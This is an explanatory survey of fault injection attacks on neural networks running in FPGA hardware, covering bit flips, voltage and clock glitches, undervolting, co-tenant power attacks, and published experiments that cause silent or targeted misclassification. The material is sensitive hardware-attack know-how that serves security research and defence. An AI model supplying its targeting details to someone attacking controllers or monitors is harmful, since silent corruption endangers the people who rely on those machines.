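# Fault injection attacks on neural networks in FPGA hardware: how bit flips and voltage glitches corrupt control and monitoring, and what the defences cost

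## What does a neural network look like inside an FPGA, and where can it go wrong?

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip with logic and wiring that the user sets by loading a file and can change later by loading another. Many embedded systems run a neural network on an FPGA. The network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training fixes the numbers it multiplies by, which are called weights.

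A fault is a wrong value or operation in the hardware, whatever its cause. Fault injection means causing faults on purpose, to attack a device or to test it. A fault can make a network's output wrong even when the software is correct, the model file is intact and the input is genuine. If nothing raises an error, the result is called silent corruption. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trace research on such faults to a 1975 paper on cosmic rays and satellite circuits, and attackers' interest in them to a 1997 theoretical model which showed that hardware faults could compromise encryption. Someone who attacks an encryption chip this way usually wants its key, but someone who attacks a network that steers or monitors a machine may simply want it to produce the wrong output.

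### Why controllers and monitors use FPGAs

The main reason to run a neural network on an FPGA is timing. Forcha, Kajekusumadhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* that a circuit that runs only one network can deliver each result after a short, predictable delay, which a graphics processor that works through its inputs in batches does not guarantee. The circuit also uses energy only for the number of bits the network needs.

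*hls4ml* (Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tool that turns trained networks into circuits, describes several uses and how fast they run. In a fusion device, a network on an FPGA tracked plasma instabilities for feedback control, taking 7.7 microseconds per result and 17.6 microseconds from sensor to output. Two detectors at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, use FPGAs to decide which collisions to keep, typically within about 10 microseconds. Some uses are slower, such as a prototype that labels road scenes for self-driving cars in about 5 milliseconds and a prototype heart monitor that is of interest because it draws under 2 watts. At the fast end of this range, no person and hardly any ordinary software can check an output before the machine acts on it.

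### The parts of the chip

Most of an FPGA is a grid of look-up tables and flip-flops connected by programmable wiring. A look-up table (LUT) is a tiny memory that holds the truth table of a logic function, which lists the output for every combination of inputs. A LUT with six inputs, the usual size on AMD's chips, has 64 entries. An AND gate with two inputs needs only four: 0, 0, 0, 1. A flip-flop holds a single bit. At each tick of the clock, it copies the value at its input and keeps it until the next tick, so that data moves through the chip in step.

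Multiplication uses many LUTs, so manufacturers add DSP slices, which are hard-wired multiply-and-add units. In the UltraScale+ chips of Xilinx, now part of AMD, one slice multiplies an 18-bit number by a 27-bit number and adds a third number of up to 48 bits, according to *Implementation of high-performance, sub-microsecond deep neural networks on FPGAs for trigger applications* (2019). Manufacturers also add block RAM, on-chip memory for data such as weights and intermediate results, but it is scarce. *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks* (2020) lists 145,440 LUTs, 1,152 DSP slices and 720 block RAMs of 18 kilobits each for one Xilinx chip, the KU025. Together, those block RAMs hold about 1.7 megabytes. ResNet50, a common image classifier, has 25.6 million weights, which take up 25.6 megabytes even at one byte each, so on this chip most of the weights would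 have to be stored in a separate memory chip beside the FPGA.

Configuration memory defines the circuit by holding the entries of every LUT and the setting of every switch in the wiring. These FPGAs normally load it once, when the device starts. A bit flip is a stored or transmitted bit that changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and in configuration memory it changes the circuit rather than the data. Suppose the first entry of the AND gate above flips, so that the table reads 1, 0, 0, 1. The gate now outputs 1 whenever its two inputs match.

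Finally, two networks of wires reach every part of the chip. One carries the clock, and the other, the power distribution network, carries the supply voltage. *Design paradigms of intelligent control systems on a chip* (2018) describes a single core voltage that feeds both the logic gates and the flip-flops. A glitch is a brief, deliberate disturbance of the supply voltage or the clock. Because the whole chip shares these wires, a glitch can cause faults far from where it enters. The fault is usually a timing violation, in which a signal reaches a flip-flop too late to be stored correctly.

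### One neuron, from stored weight to output

A layer of a network consists of many neurons. Each multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. For a neuron with the weights +5, −3 and +2 and the inputs 10, 4 and 7, the total is 50 − 12 + 14 = 52. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, this neuron outputs 52.

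*FINN-R* (Blott, Preusser and colleagues, 2018) describes the same computation in hardware, using FINN, a Xilinx tool that builds accelerators (circuits for running neural networks). A processing element reads several weights at once from weight memory and multiplies them by their inputs in parallel. An adder tree sums the products. Neurons often have hundreds or thousands of weights, too many to process in one clock cycle, so an accumulator keeps a running total over many cycles. At the end, the circuit compares the total with stored thresholds and outputs a number of a few bits. Other designs apply ReLU and scale the total back down. The output then goes to the next layer, directly or through a buffer.

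Designers can arrange this hardware in two different ways. The first, a general engine, has one large block of multiply-and-add units, and the network's layers pass through it one after another. The block is often a systolic array, a grid in which each unit passes its data to its neighbour at regular intervals. On AMD's FPGAs, the standard general engine is the Deep Learning Processor Unit (DPU), which AMD supplies ready-made. *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems* (Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues, 2025) explains that the DPU's instruction engine schedules the work, its on-chip buffers hold intermediate results, and the weights stay in external memory. The user can run another network by loading new weights and instructions, without changing the circuit. AMD keeps the details of the design confidential, which makes its weak points harder for both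 attackers and defenders to study.

The alternative is a circuit built for one network only. FINN usually gives every layer its own engine, and all the engines work at the same time, each starting as soon as the layer before it produces output. The hls4ml tool also gives each layer its own circuit. Its "Resource" setting keeps the weights in block RAM and reuses the multipliers. Its "Latency" setting builds the weights into the multipliers, so a weight of zero needs no multiplier and many others need only a few shifts and additions. Giving each layer its own circuit takes up more of the chip, and *CGRA4ML* (2024) notes that networks with tens to hundreds of layers soon outgrow even the largest FPGAs. Blott and colleagues treat the two arrangements as the ends of a range, and their tool can also send several layers through a shared engine.

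### Where a fault can strike

How long a fault lasts matters to whoever has to deal with it. A transient fault corrupts one computation, while a persistent fault remains until someone reloads the data or the circuit.

| Place | What a fault there does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in external memory or block RAM | The same wrong weight enters every computation that uses it | Persistent, until the weights reload |
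| Weights that are part of the logic | The circuit multiplies by a wrong constant | Persistent, until the circuit reloads |
| Intermediate values | Later layers work from a wrong number | Transient: the next input overwrites it |
| Arithmetic (DSP slices, adders) | A product or a sum comes out wrong | Transient |
| Control logic (counters, sequencing) | A layer reads the wrong data, stops early or never finishes | Transient if the circuit recovers, otherwise until a reset |
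| Instructions (general engines only) | The engine performs the wrong operation or fetches from the wrong address | Persistent in memory, transient in a copy on its way to the engine |
| Configuration memory | The logic or the wiring changes | Persistent, until something rewrites the bit |

Real designs don't always fit these categories neatly. A DPU copies weights from external memory into on-chip buffers, so a flip in a buffer disappears with the next transfer, while a flip in external memory remains. Some networks carry an internal state from one input to the next, which can let a wrong intermediate value persist. A fault can also last much longer than the disturbance that caused it. A glitch of a few nanoseconds while weights are being written to block RAM can leave a wrong weight there long after the voltage has recovered.

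Buccellato and colleagues measured the effects of faults in configuration memory, the place in the table that looks least like part of a neural network. They used Kria KV260 boards, which carry an AMD FPGA with a built-in processor. In each trial, they flipped one random bit in the part of the configuration file that defines the DPU, loaded the altered file and classified 500 images. They ran 5,000 trials for each of fourteen image classifiers. They used real FPGAs but emulated the faults, without particle strikes or glitches.

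About 86% of the flips changed none of the 500 outputs, largely because many configuration bits control no active logic. Another 5.9% changed the labels of up to a tenth of the images, and 6.6% changed more. Flips in the wiring were the most harmful, with 17.1% altering at least one label, compared with 14.7% for LUTs and 11.2% for flip-flops. A further 1.1% of all flips made the device halt or crash, though that figure needs some caution because it is higher than the rate for any single type of resource in the same results. An operator can notice that a device has stopped, but the wrong labels looked no different from correct ones.

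The mix of outcomes hardly varied among the fourteen networks. That makes sense for a general engine, because every layer of every network runs on the same units, so one damaged unit can affect them all. In a FINN or hls4ml circuit with separate hardware for each layer, a similar flip would usually damage one layer directly. The experiment covered only the DPU, so it doesn't show whether dedicated circuits are safer, and one bad layer can be enough to spoil the output.

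### How much damage one bit can do

Training usually produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantisation stores them in fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers with a scale factor. If the scale factor is 0.01, the integer +5 represents a weight of 0.05. AMD's software for the DPU quantises both weights and intermediate values, using sample data to choose the scale factors. Blott and colleagues report little or no loss of accuracy at 8 bits, and recommend retraining below that. The logic needed for a multiplication grows roughly with the product of the two numbers' widths, so halving both widths cuts it to about a quarter.

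Quantisation also changes what a bit flip can do. In the usual 8-bit format, from the lowest bit up, the bits count for 1, 2, 4 and so on to 64, and the top bit counts for −128. The weight +5 is 00000101. Flipping its lowest bit gives 00000100, or +4, which changes the earlier neuron's total from 52 to 42. Flipping its top bit instead gives 10000101, or 5 − 128 = −123, which changes the total from 52 to −1,228, and ReLU turns that into zero.

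The same weight, 0.05, can also be stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, which has one bit for the sign, 8 for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. This format represents 0.05 as roughly 1.6 × 2⁻⁵. It stores the exponent with 127 added, so −5 becomes 122, or 01111010. Flipping the top bit of the stored exponent gives 11111010, or 250, which means an exponent of 123. The weight is now 1.6 × 2¹²³, about 1.7 × 10³⁷, and every other term in the neuron's total is negligible next to a number of that size. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes 0.05 by less than a hundred-millionth.

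The 8-bit format limits how far a bit flip can change a stored weight. With a scale factor of 0.01, the weight stays between −1.28 and +1.27 whichever bits flip. But a random flip is more likely to hit the most damaging bit, because the top bit is one of only 8, while the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight is one of 32. The limit also doesn't apply to the running total, because the accumulator has many more bits. A flip in a bit worth 2²⁰ shifts the total by about a million, unless the design clips it afterwards. The only way to know how much accuracy a whole network loses is to measure it.

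### Accidents and attackers

The most studied accidental faults on FPGAs come from radiation. A particle strikes a memory cell and flips its bit, which is called a single-event upset. The cell isn't damaged and works normally once it is rewritten. Upsets are a constant concern in space and also occur, rarely, on the ground. Liu and colleagues mention an election computer that counted 4,096 extra votes, which they attribute to a cosmic ray. The number is 2¹², the amount a binary counter gains when its thirteenth bit flips from 0 to 1.

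Ageing and manufacturing defects leave a cell or wire permanently stuck at 0 or 1, and reloading does not repair it. Buccellato and colleagues consider such failures orders of magnitude rarer than upsets in configuration memory.

A flipped bit has the same consequences whether radiation or an attacker caused it, so radiation tests are useful for studying attacks. But their averages do not carry over to attacks. Radiation strikes at random, and about six in seven random flips in the DPU's configuration were harmless. An attacker with any control over where or when a flip occurs will look for the harmful ones.

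How much control an attacker has depends on access. An attacker with the board on a bench can disturb the supply voltage or the clock, hold an electromagnetic coil over the chip, or aim a laser at it. Liu and colleagues estimate that the equipment costs $50 to $600 for voltage and clock attacks, $4,000 or more for electromagnetic attacks, and from $500 to more than $50,000 for laser attacks. These are rough prices for attacks on chips in general. The cheap methods are imprecise, since a disturbed supply voltage affects the whole chip. A laser can flip a single bit, but the attacker first has to open the chip's package.

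Some researchers have proposed that cloud providers let several customers use one FPGA at the same time. A co-tenant, meaning another customer whose circuit runs on the same chip, could then attack the victim's circuit without lab equipment. *DeepStrike* (Luo, Gongye and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual assumptions. The two circuits have no connection and share no data, but they draw on the same power distribution network, so a circuit that suddenly consumes a lot of power can pull down its neighbour's voltage. The attacker in the paper does not know how the victim built the neural network and cannot see its inputs or outputs. Cloud providers more commonly let customers take turns, which rules this attack out. A controller inside a machine has no co-tenants, and the nearest equivalent would be a circuit block from an outside supplier that somebody has tampered with.

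In some designs, an attacker can inject faults using software alone. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same row of a memory chip over and over until cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge and their bits flip. This works on external memory of the kind that holds a DPU's weights, but not on block RAM. Software may also be able to rewrite the FPGA's circuit, because many modern FPGAs accept a new configuration for one region while the rest keeps running. In the experiment on the Kria boards, a program on the board's own processor flipped the configuration bits and reloaded the DPU. That program had every permission it needed. An intruder with the same permissions could replace the whole network, and would choose a bit flip mainly because it is harder to find afterwards.

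## How does a disturbed voltage or clock become a wrong number?

A glitch on the supply or the clock usually causes a timing violation rather than flipping a stored bit directly. An attacker can do this by slowing the signals down or making the clock tick too early.

### The timing condition

After each tick of the clock, a flip-flop puts its new bit on its output, and the signal travels through the logic to the next flip-flop. It has to arrive there slightly before the next tick, because a flip-flop cannot reliably store an input that is still changing. This short period of stability is called the set-up time. The circuit works as long as

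clock period ≥ register delay + longest logic delay + set-up time

where the register delay is the time the flip-flop needs to update its output. Zussa, Dutertre and colleagues (2013), in *Power supply glitch induced faults on FPGA*, give the same condition with a small correction, because the clock reaches different flip-flops at slightly different moments. The time left over is called slack.

Logic slows down as the supply voltage falls. A transistor conducts properly only above a threshold voltage, Vt, and the closer the supply comes to that threshold, the longer the transistor takes to charge the wire it drives. A common approximation is

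delay ∝ V / (V − Vt)^a

where V is the supply voltage and a is a constant between 1 and 2 that depends on the manufacturing process.

In an example circuit with a 10-nanosecond clock, the slowest path takes 8.5 ns at 1.0 V, including the register delay and the set-up time. Vt is 0.4 V and a is 1.3.

| Supply voltage | V / (V − Vt)^a | Time the path needs | Result with a 10 ns clock |
|---|---|---|---|
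| 1.00 V | 1.94 | 8.5 ns | Passes with 1.5 ns of slack |
| 0.90 V | 2.22 | about 9.7 ns | Passes with 0.3 ns of slack |
| 0.85 V | 2.40 | about 10.5 ns | Fails |

A path that needs 8.5 ns at 1.0 V fails below about 0.88 V. A path in the same circuit that needs only 6 ns at 1.0 V would keep working down to about 0.71 V, so a mild glitch affects only the slowest paths. Shortening one clock cycle to less than 8.5 ns would make the slower path fail even at full voltage.

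Multipliers often contain those slow paths. A circuit multiplies two 8-bit numbers by adding up eight shifted rows of bits, and a carry may have to pass through many positions before the top bits of the answer settle. Designers also leave multipliers little time. *Derailed*, by Ordoñez and Yang, describes a DPU on a Kria KV260 board whose DSP slices run at 500 MHz, twice the frequency of its control unit, so each step has 2 ns. In other designs, the slowest path may be a long stretch of wiring.

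A stronger glitch also disrupts the faster paths, but it may make the whole device hang. Zussa and colleagues attacked an encryption circuit on a Xilinx Spartan-3A FPGA. The circuit processes data in an initial round and ten further rounds, and they could cause faults in every round except the initial one, which has very little logic. Any clock cycle short enough to corrupt that round also disrupted the control logic, and the circuit got stuck.

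### What the flip-flop stores

When a signal changes very close to the clock tick, the flip-flop can become metastable, meaning its output hovers between 0 and 1 before settling on one of them. It may still settle on the correct value, and the same glitch on the same data can give different results. When the signal arrives clearly too late, the flip-flop predictably stores whatever value was at its input at the tick.

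If the clock ticks before a calculation finishes, a register may store a stale bit from the previous calculation. In a number with many bits, some may have updated while others have not. Suppose an accumulator holds 63, or 00111111, and the next product is 1. In a simple adder, each bit waits for a carry from the bit below, so the output passes through 62, 60, 56, 48, 32 and 0 before it reaches 64. A clock tick just before the last carry stores 0, which is neither the old total nor the new one.

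The data also affects the timing. If the accumulator holds 64 and the next product is 1, only the lowest bit changes, and the correct answer is ready almost at once. So the same glitch at the same moment can corrupt the result for one image but not for the next.

Weights can go wrong in the same way while they move from external memory to the chip. *Deep-Dup* (2020) describes an attack in which a voltage drop slows this transfer while the clock speed stays the same, so the on-chip buffer stores the previous weight a second time. In the earlier neuron, whose inputs were 10, 4 and 7, replacing the weight −3 with a second +5 would raise the total from 52 to 50 + 20 + 14 = 84.

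### Ways to cause a timing violation

| Method | Effect | Where it acts | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch on the external supply | Logic slows down for a few clock cycles | Everything on that supply | Access to the supply wiring |
| Shortened clock cycle | The tick comes before the logic has finished | Everything on that clock | Control of the clock |
| Electromagnetic pulse | The voltage drops locally, and flip-flops may also misread their inputs | Mainly near the coil | A coil close to the chip |
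| Power-hungry circuit on the chip | The shared supply voltage drops and logic slows down | Everything on the shared supply | A circuit on the same chip |

Zussa and colleagues (2013) tested whether supply glitches and clock glitches cause faults through the same mechanism. Using 1,000 random pairs of message and key, they shortened one clock cycle in small steps for each encryption round until the first fault appeared, then repeated the process with supply glitches of growing strength. They report that the two methods produced identical faults, which is good evidence that both break the timing condition. Zussa, Dutertre and colleagues (2012) had reached the same conclusion for changes in clock, supply voltage and temperature in *Investigation of timing constraints violation as a fault injection means*. The 2013 tests were on encryption, but the same timing condition applies to the multipliers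 of a neural network.

A clock glitch can shorten a single chosen cycle, while a supply glitch also slows the cycles around it. The voltage inside the chip also doesn't follow the attacker's pulse exactly. Zussa, Dutertre and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of the fault injection mechanism*, measured the voltage inside the same type of FPGA and found that it swings up and down several times after each edge of a pulse. This explained why briefly raising the supply voltage can cause faults, even though a higher voltage makes logic faster. The faults occurred in the dips that followed, which lasted about 20 ns, or two clock cycles. A steady increase in voltage caused no faults in the encryption circuit.

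Breier and Hou (2022) point out in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* that an attacker cannot glitch the clock from outside if the device generates its own. Ordoñez and Yang avoided this problem by building the glitch circuit into the FPGA, next to the DPU. The circuit switches between two clocks with the same frequency but different phases, which makes a clock cycle irregular at each switch. A real attacker would first have to get such a circuit into the victim's design.

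An electromagnetic pulse attack requires no connection to the chip's power supply, and Breier and Hou note that it usually works without opening the package. How the pulse causes faults is less settled. According to Liu and colleagues, some experiments point to timing violations and others to direct disturbance of flip-flops as they sample their inputs, and both can happen in one attack. The timing condition therefore doesn't explain every fault caused by a pulse.

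A circuit on the same chip can lower the voltage simply by drawing current. *Mercury* (2023), a paper on spying on accelerators through their power use, gives the usual formula for the drop:

V_drop = I × R + L × di/dt

Here, I is the current, R and L are the resistance and inductance of the supply wiring, and di/dt is how fast the current changes. The first term lasts as long as the current flows. The second appears only while the current is changing, so a circuit that switches on abruptly lowers the voltage more than one that draws the same current steadily. With invented values of 10 amperes, 5 milliohms and 10 picohenries, the steady drop is 50 millivolts (mV). If the current rises from zero within 1 ns, the second term briefly adds 100 mV. In the worked example, the total drop of 150 mV would lower the supply from 1.0 V to 0.85 V and make the slowest path fail. Luo and colleagues used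 this kind of abruptly switching circuit to attack a co-tenant's neural network.

Circuits in an FPGA can also cause faults in an ordinary processor on the same chip. Many embedded boards use such a combined chip, and the two parts can share a power distribution network. Gross, Krautter and colleagues (2023), in *FPGA Needle*, ran power-hungry FPGA circuits on two of these boards and caused faults in the processor. One test program added 1 to a counter 500 times. Of 1,000 wrong totals on one board, 463 were between 450 and 499, as if the processor had skipped some additions, and 23 were slightly above 500, as if it had repeated some. The circuits also corrupted data on its way from memory to the processor. The attack was hard to control under Linux because the board often crashed. In an embedded system, the processor often prepares the network's input and passes on its output, so an attack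 like this could spoil the result even when the accelerator works correctly.

### Reading the voltage from inside the chip

Someone who shares a chip but has no physical access to the board can still measure the chip's voltage, because the speed of the logic depends on it. The usual sensor, a time-to-digital converter, sends a clock edge down a chain of identical buffers, and a row of flip-flops records how far the edge has travelled by the next clock tick. By the formula above, an edge that passes 100 buffers at 1.0 V would pass about 81 at 0.85 V.

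Converting such counts to volts requires calibrating the sensor at known voltages. Zussa and colleagues calibrated theirs in a 2014 study. It distinguished steps of about 20 mV and gave a new reading every 5 ns. On their FPGA, delay varied roughly linearly with voltage, so the formula in the worked example is only one possible approximation.

The readings also show what other circuits are doing, since every burst of activity lowers the voltage a little. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) used such sensors on a PYNQ-Z2 board to reconstruct recognisable versions of the images a neighbouring network was processing. The researchers made the task easier by slowing the network and amplifying the signal, and only two circuits shared the chip. An attacker who wants to inject faults needs much less information, because knowing when a certain layer starts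 is enough. A defender can use the same kind of sensor to detect a glitch.

### When the voltage stays low

Engineers sometimes save energy by undervolting a chip, which means running it below its normal voltage for long periods. Their studies show how an accelerator fails when the voltage is constantly low. Attackers may also be able to undervolt a chip, because some systems let software set the voltage. Breier and Hou mention CLKSCREW, an attack that used only software to push a Nexus 6 phone's processor outside its recommended voltage and frequency.

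Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, lowered the core voltage of three identical ZCU102 boards running five image classifiers on AMD's DPU. Manufacturers leave a wide margin for bad conditions, so on average accuracy did not fall until the voltage had dropped by a third, from the normal 850 mV to about 570 mV. The path in the worked example has a much smaller margin and fails after a drop of 12%. Below 570 mV, accuracy on the boards fell quickly. At about 540 mV it was no better than chance, and any further reduction made the FPGA stop responding.

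About 30 mV separated full accuracy from a crash. The lowest safe voltage differed by 31 mV among the three boards, so a voltage that corrupts one board's output may have no effect on another. An attacker who wants silent corruption would have to hit that narrow range for the particular chip.

The same experiment supports the timing explanation. Between 560 and 545 mV, slowing the DPU's clock from 333 to 250 MHz restored full accuracy, because every signal had more time to arrive. The boards also made fewer errors at 52°C than at 34°C, because the logic in this newer generation of chips speeds up as it warms. In older chips, heating can cause timing faults.

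In some older Xilinx chips, block RAM has its own supply line, so researchers can lower its voltage without slowing the rest of the logic. *Power and Accuracy of Multi-Layer Perceptrons (MLPs) under Reduced-voltage FPGA BRAMs Operation* (Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman, 2020) describes doing this on four boards, each running a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with its weights in block RAM. The first faults appeared about 405 mV below the normal 1 V, but the network lost no accuracy over roughly the next 20 mV of reduction.

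The boards differed widely after that. Just before it crashed, the worst one had 334.7 faults per megabit, about one bit in 3,000, and lost 3.46% in accuracy. The best had 36.9 faults per megabit and lost 0.28%. On the worst board, over 90% of the faults were in 1.8% of the block RAMs. Keeping weights out of those blocks and switching on the memory's built-in error correction limited the loss to 0.1%.

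*MoRS* (2021), a study of undervolted memory on the same three types of board, notes that most faults recur in the same places, but that these places differ even between two chips of the same model. An attacker with access to a particular chip could therefore learn in advance which stored weights would go wrong, though a fault map made on another chip would be of little use.

Ordoñez and Yang cite *On the Resilience of Deep Learning for Reduced-voltage FPGAs* (Givaki, Salami and colleagues, 2020) for their claim that an undervolting attack produced a fault rate of 30% and reduced a network's accuracy by only 4.92%. The cited paper describes neither an attack nor that loss of accuracy.

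Givaki and colleagues simulated training two small networks to test whether a network could be trained at low voltage. They added faults from maps recorded on real FPGAs, where fewer than 0.1% of the memory bits were faulty. The networks learned almost as well as without faults, but more slowly. In the four cases the paper lists, training at the lowest voltage took 3% to 39% more steps than at the lowest safe voltage.

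A separate simulation scattered random faults through the memory at much higher rates. Accuracy stayed high up to a fault rate of about 25%, then started to fall, and collapsed somewhere between 30% and 40%. At 30%, a network that used the smooth function tanh in its neurons was 4.92% more accurate than a version that used ReLU. This figure compares two damaged networks, so it does not show how much accuracy either lost.

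We can learn little about a network in use, even from the correct findings. During training, a network can adjust its weights to compensate for faults that stay in the same place, but it can't do this once training is finished. In the digit experiment on real boards, one faulty bit in 3,000 reduced accuracy by 3.46%.

### Faults that enter while a circuit loads

A glitch can also corrupt the circuit itself if it occurs during partial reconfiguration, when the FPGA loads a new circuit into one region while the others keep running. Chaudhuri, Nassar and colleagues (2024) tested this attack on a physical Pynq-Z1 board in *Hacking the Fabric*. A loading circuit in the FPGA copied the configuration file into a buffer, then wrote it to configuration memory. During the copying, which takes milliseconds, power-hungry circuits elsewhere on the chip pulled down the shared voltage and corrupted the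 file.

The attacker can then switch those circuits off, because the fault is now part of the victim's circuit and remains until someone reloads that circuit. This leaves little for a voltage sensor to detect.

One of the targets was a multiply-accumulate unit, the basic part of a neural network accelerator. The researchers loaded the unit during an attack, fed it pairs of random numbers between 1 and 10, and compared its running total with the correct one. At the seven points they list, the total was wrong by 66% to 84%. After 1,000 pairs, it was 7,673 instead of roughly 29,500. They tested one unit on its own, so the experiment does not show how many labels a complete network would get wrong.

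Their other tests suggest that the attack is less reliable than this case implies. Configuration files normally include a cyclic redundancy check, a short code calculated from the file's contents and used to detect changes to them. With the check on, the loading circuit detected the corruption in a simple design that blinks lights and did not load it. The attack still stopped the victim's circuit from starting, but it caused no silent corruption. With the check off, the researchers loaded three such designs in 200 rounds, and only one of the three ever malfunctioned. The faulty multiply-accumulate unit did load, so the check was presumably off in that test too. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that encrypting the configuration file disables the check, so a designer who encrypts the file to keep it secret may need another way to detect such corruption.

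## What have glitch attacks on FPGA accelerators achieved?

Since 2020, several groups have used timing violations to attack complete neural networks on real FPGAs. Some attacks make a network wrong more often. Others push it towards a particular wrong answer or stop it from giving a particular right one, sometimes with only a few well-timed faults. In one experiment on a large FPGA, however, the attack did not reduce the network's accuracy.

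### Making a network wrong more often

*Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration. The researchers ran nine image classifiers on an accelerator in a Xilinx FPGA and occasionally glitched its clock, disturbing it briefly each time. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without knowing anything about the networks, the researchers made eight of the nine misclassify over 98% of the images by glitching 10% of the clock cycles used for computation. When they knew the details of the network and the input images, glitching at most 1.7% of the cycles made ResNet50 misclassify every test image. The faults affected only intermediate results, so checking the stored weights afterwards would not reveal the attack.

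Glitching ten per cent of the cycles would take close, sustained control of the clock. On the Kria board that Ordoñez and Yang used, ResNet50 takes about 8.5 milliseconds per image, or over four million cycles of the multipliers' clock, so an attacker would have to disturb over 400,000 cycles for every image.

A co-tenant has no access to the victim's clock, so it has to attack through the shared supply voltage. Luo and colleagues tested this on a PYNQ-Z1, a small development board. They attacked LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. LeNet-5 has two convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image, then a pooling layer, which shrinks the result, and two fully connected layers, in which each neuron takes input from every value in the previous layer. The network used 8-bit numbers and classified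 96.17% of the test digits correctly on the FPGA.

The attacker's circuit had a voltage sensor, a detector that used the sensor's readings to recognise when the network started running, and a small memory that held a schedule for drawing power. Convolutional layers make the voltage fluctuate more than pooling layers do, and the voltage settles between layers, so the attacker can tell the layers apart after watching the network classify ordinary images. At the scheduled moments, a circuit that drew a lot of power and used about 15% of the chip's logic pulled the voltage down in very short bursts, which the paper calls strikes.

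Luo and colleagues attacked one layer at a time. Accuracy fell most when they targeted the second convolutional layer, where 4,500 strikes reduced it by 14 percentage points, to about 82%. The same number of strikes at random moments did much less damage, as one would expect, because random strikes are spread over the whole run and some hit the pauses between layers or computations that tolerate faults well.

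The second convolutional layer suffered most partly because of its size, which makes it run for longer than the first and leaves time for more strikes. It also does its multiplications in DSP slices, which, as in the DPU, often run at double speed and have little timing slack. But the first fully connected layer, which also uses DSP slices and runs for even longer, lost much less accuracy under the same number of strikes.

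To explain this, the researchers tested DSP slices separately with 10,000 random inputs and found two kinds of fault. Sometimes a slice was late and repeated its previous result, and sometimes its output was wrong in no obvious pattern. A fully connected layer adds up a long series of products, so a product that arrives one cycle late can still be included in the total. Convolutional layers involve more multiplications, so they may suffer more of the irregular faults. This explanation is plausible, but the faults were recorded in isolated DSP slices, not inside the two layers.

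The attacker in this experiment is supposed to know nothing about the network, but Ordoñez and Yang count DeepStrike among the attacks that need partial knowledge, because they think it relies on knowing the architecture. Luo and colleagues also found the most sensitive layer by measuring the network's accuracy, which their attacker cannot see. The voltage sensor can show when each layer runs but not which layer is most sensitive, so a real attacker would have to guess or practise on a similar network.

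### Corrupting weights on their way to the chip

The voltage attack in *Deep-Dup* duplicates weights on their way to the chip. The researchers tested it on a ZCU104 board with six networks. Two sorted small images into ten classes, three were ImageNet classifiers, and one, YOLOv2, located objects in photographs.

The paper considers two kinds of attacker. One knows the network's architecture and weights and can use a simulated copy to choose targets. The other sees only the scores the network gives some test images. Both need to know when the weights are being transferred. The paper shows that a voltage sensor can reveal this, because the supply voltage is steadier during a transfer than during computation.

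The attacker with less knowledge corrupted 20 of the roughly 23 million packages of weights in ResNet50, where a package is the data sent to the chip in one clock cycle. The network then misclassified every picture of an ostrich. Corrupting a single package made MobileNetV2, a compact network, useless.

These figures count only the faults in the final attack. Without a copy of the network, the attacker has to search for good targets by injecting faults into the victim and reading its scores. As the paper describes the search, the attacker tries about 2,000 candidates for each package selected, so 20 packages would take some 40,000 trials, which a victim might well notice. The faults were also unreliable. One attacking circuit succeeded in 84.84% of its attempts and a second, designed to pass design checks, in 58.91%. The attacker makes up for failures by choosing extra targets during the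 search.

Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020) object in *Neighbors From Hell* that this attack would not work on accelerators that keep their weights on the chip. These would include many circuits built with FINN or hls4ml, but not a DPU.

### Attacking the final steps

Ordoñez and Yang used clock glitches to attack AMD's DPU while it ran three 8-bit ImageNet classifiers on a Kria KV260 board. They assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the networks but could see their outputs. They first injected a single glitch, lasting a few clock cycles, at different points throughout the computation and tested 300 images at each point. Accuracy fell most when the glitch came near the end, as the DPU computed the last fully connected layer. A glitch there reduced accuracy to 10% for ResNet50, 15% for MobileNetV2 and 20% for InceptionV1.

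Faults in earlier layers have more chances to disappear, because ReLU and pooling discard many values. The last fully connected layer produces one score for each class, and the highest score determines the network's answer, so a fault in a score can change the answer directly.

The DPU computes the 1,000 scores in a fixed order, up to 16 at a time, so the moment of the glitch determines which scores go wrong. Some of the 16 rise and others fall. A fall usually makes no difference, but if one score rises far enough, the network picks that class whatever the picture shows. In tests with 30,000 images, the glitch sent 93% into the chosen group of 16 classes on ResNet50, 92% on MobileNetV2 and 81% on InceptionV1. If the predictions were spread evenly, about 1.6% would fall into such a group.

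The attacker can't pick a single class within the group. But ImageNet lists many similar classes next to each other, such as dog breeds, so even a group of 16 can be a meaningful choice. When Ordoñez and Yang set the DPU to compute only 8 or 12 classes at a time, the glitch affected fewer scores and caused fewer misclassifications.

In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) attacked the step after a classifier computes its class scores. Many classifiers use softmax to turn these scores into probabilities, but small devices often save resources by using argmax, which only reports the class with the highest score. The argmax in this experiment worked sequentially, according to the survey of earlier attacks in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026).

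Such a circuit goes through the scores one by one and remembers the highest so far. Suppose the scores for four classes are:

| Class | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12 | 30 | 85 | 41 |

The circuit starts with A, replaces it with B and then with C, and keeps C because D's score of 41 is less than C's 85. If a glitch spoils the comparison between B and C, the circuit may keep B. It would then compare B with D, find that D is higher and report D. All four scores are still correct, so checking the weights or recomputing the scores would not reveal the fault.

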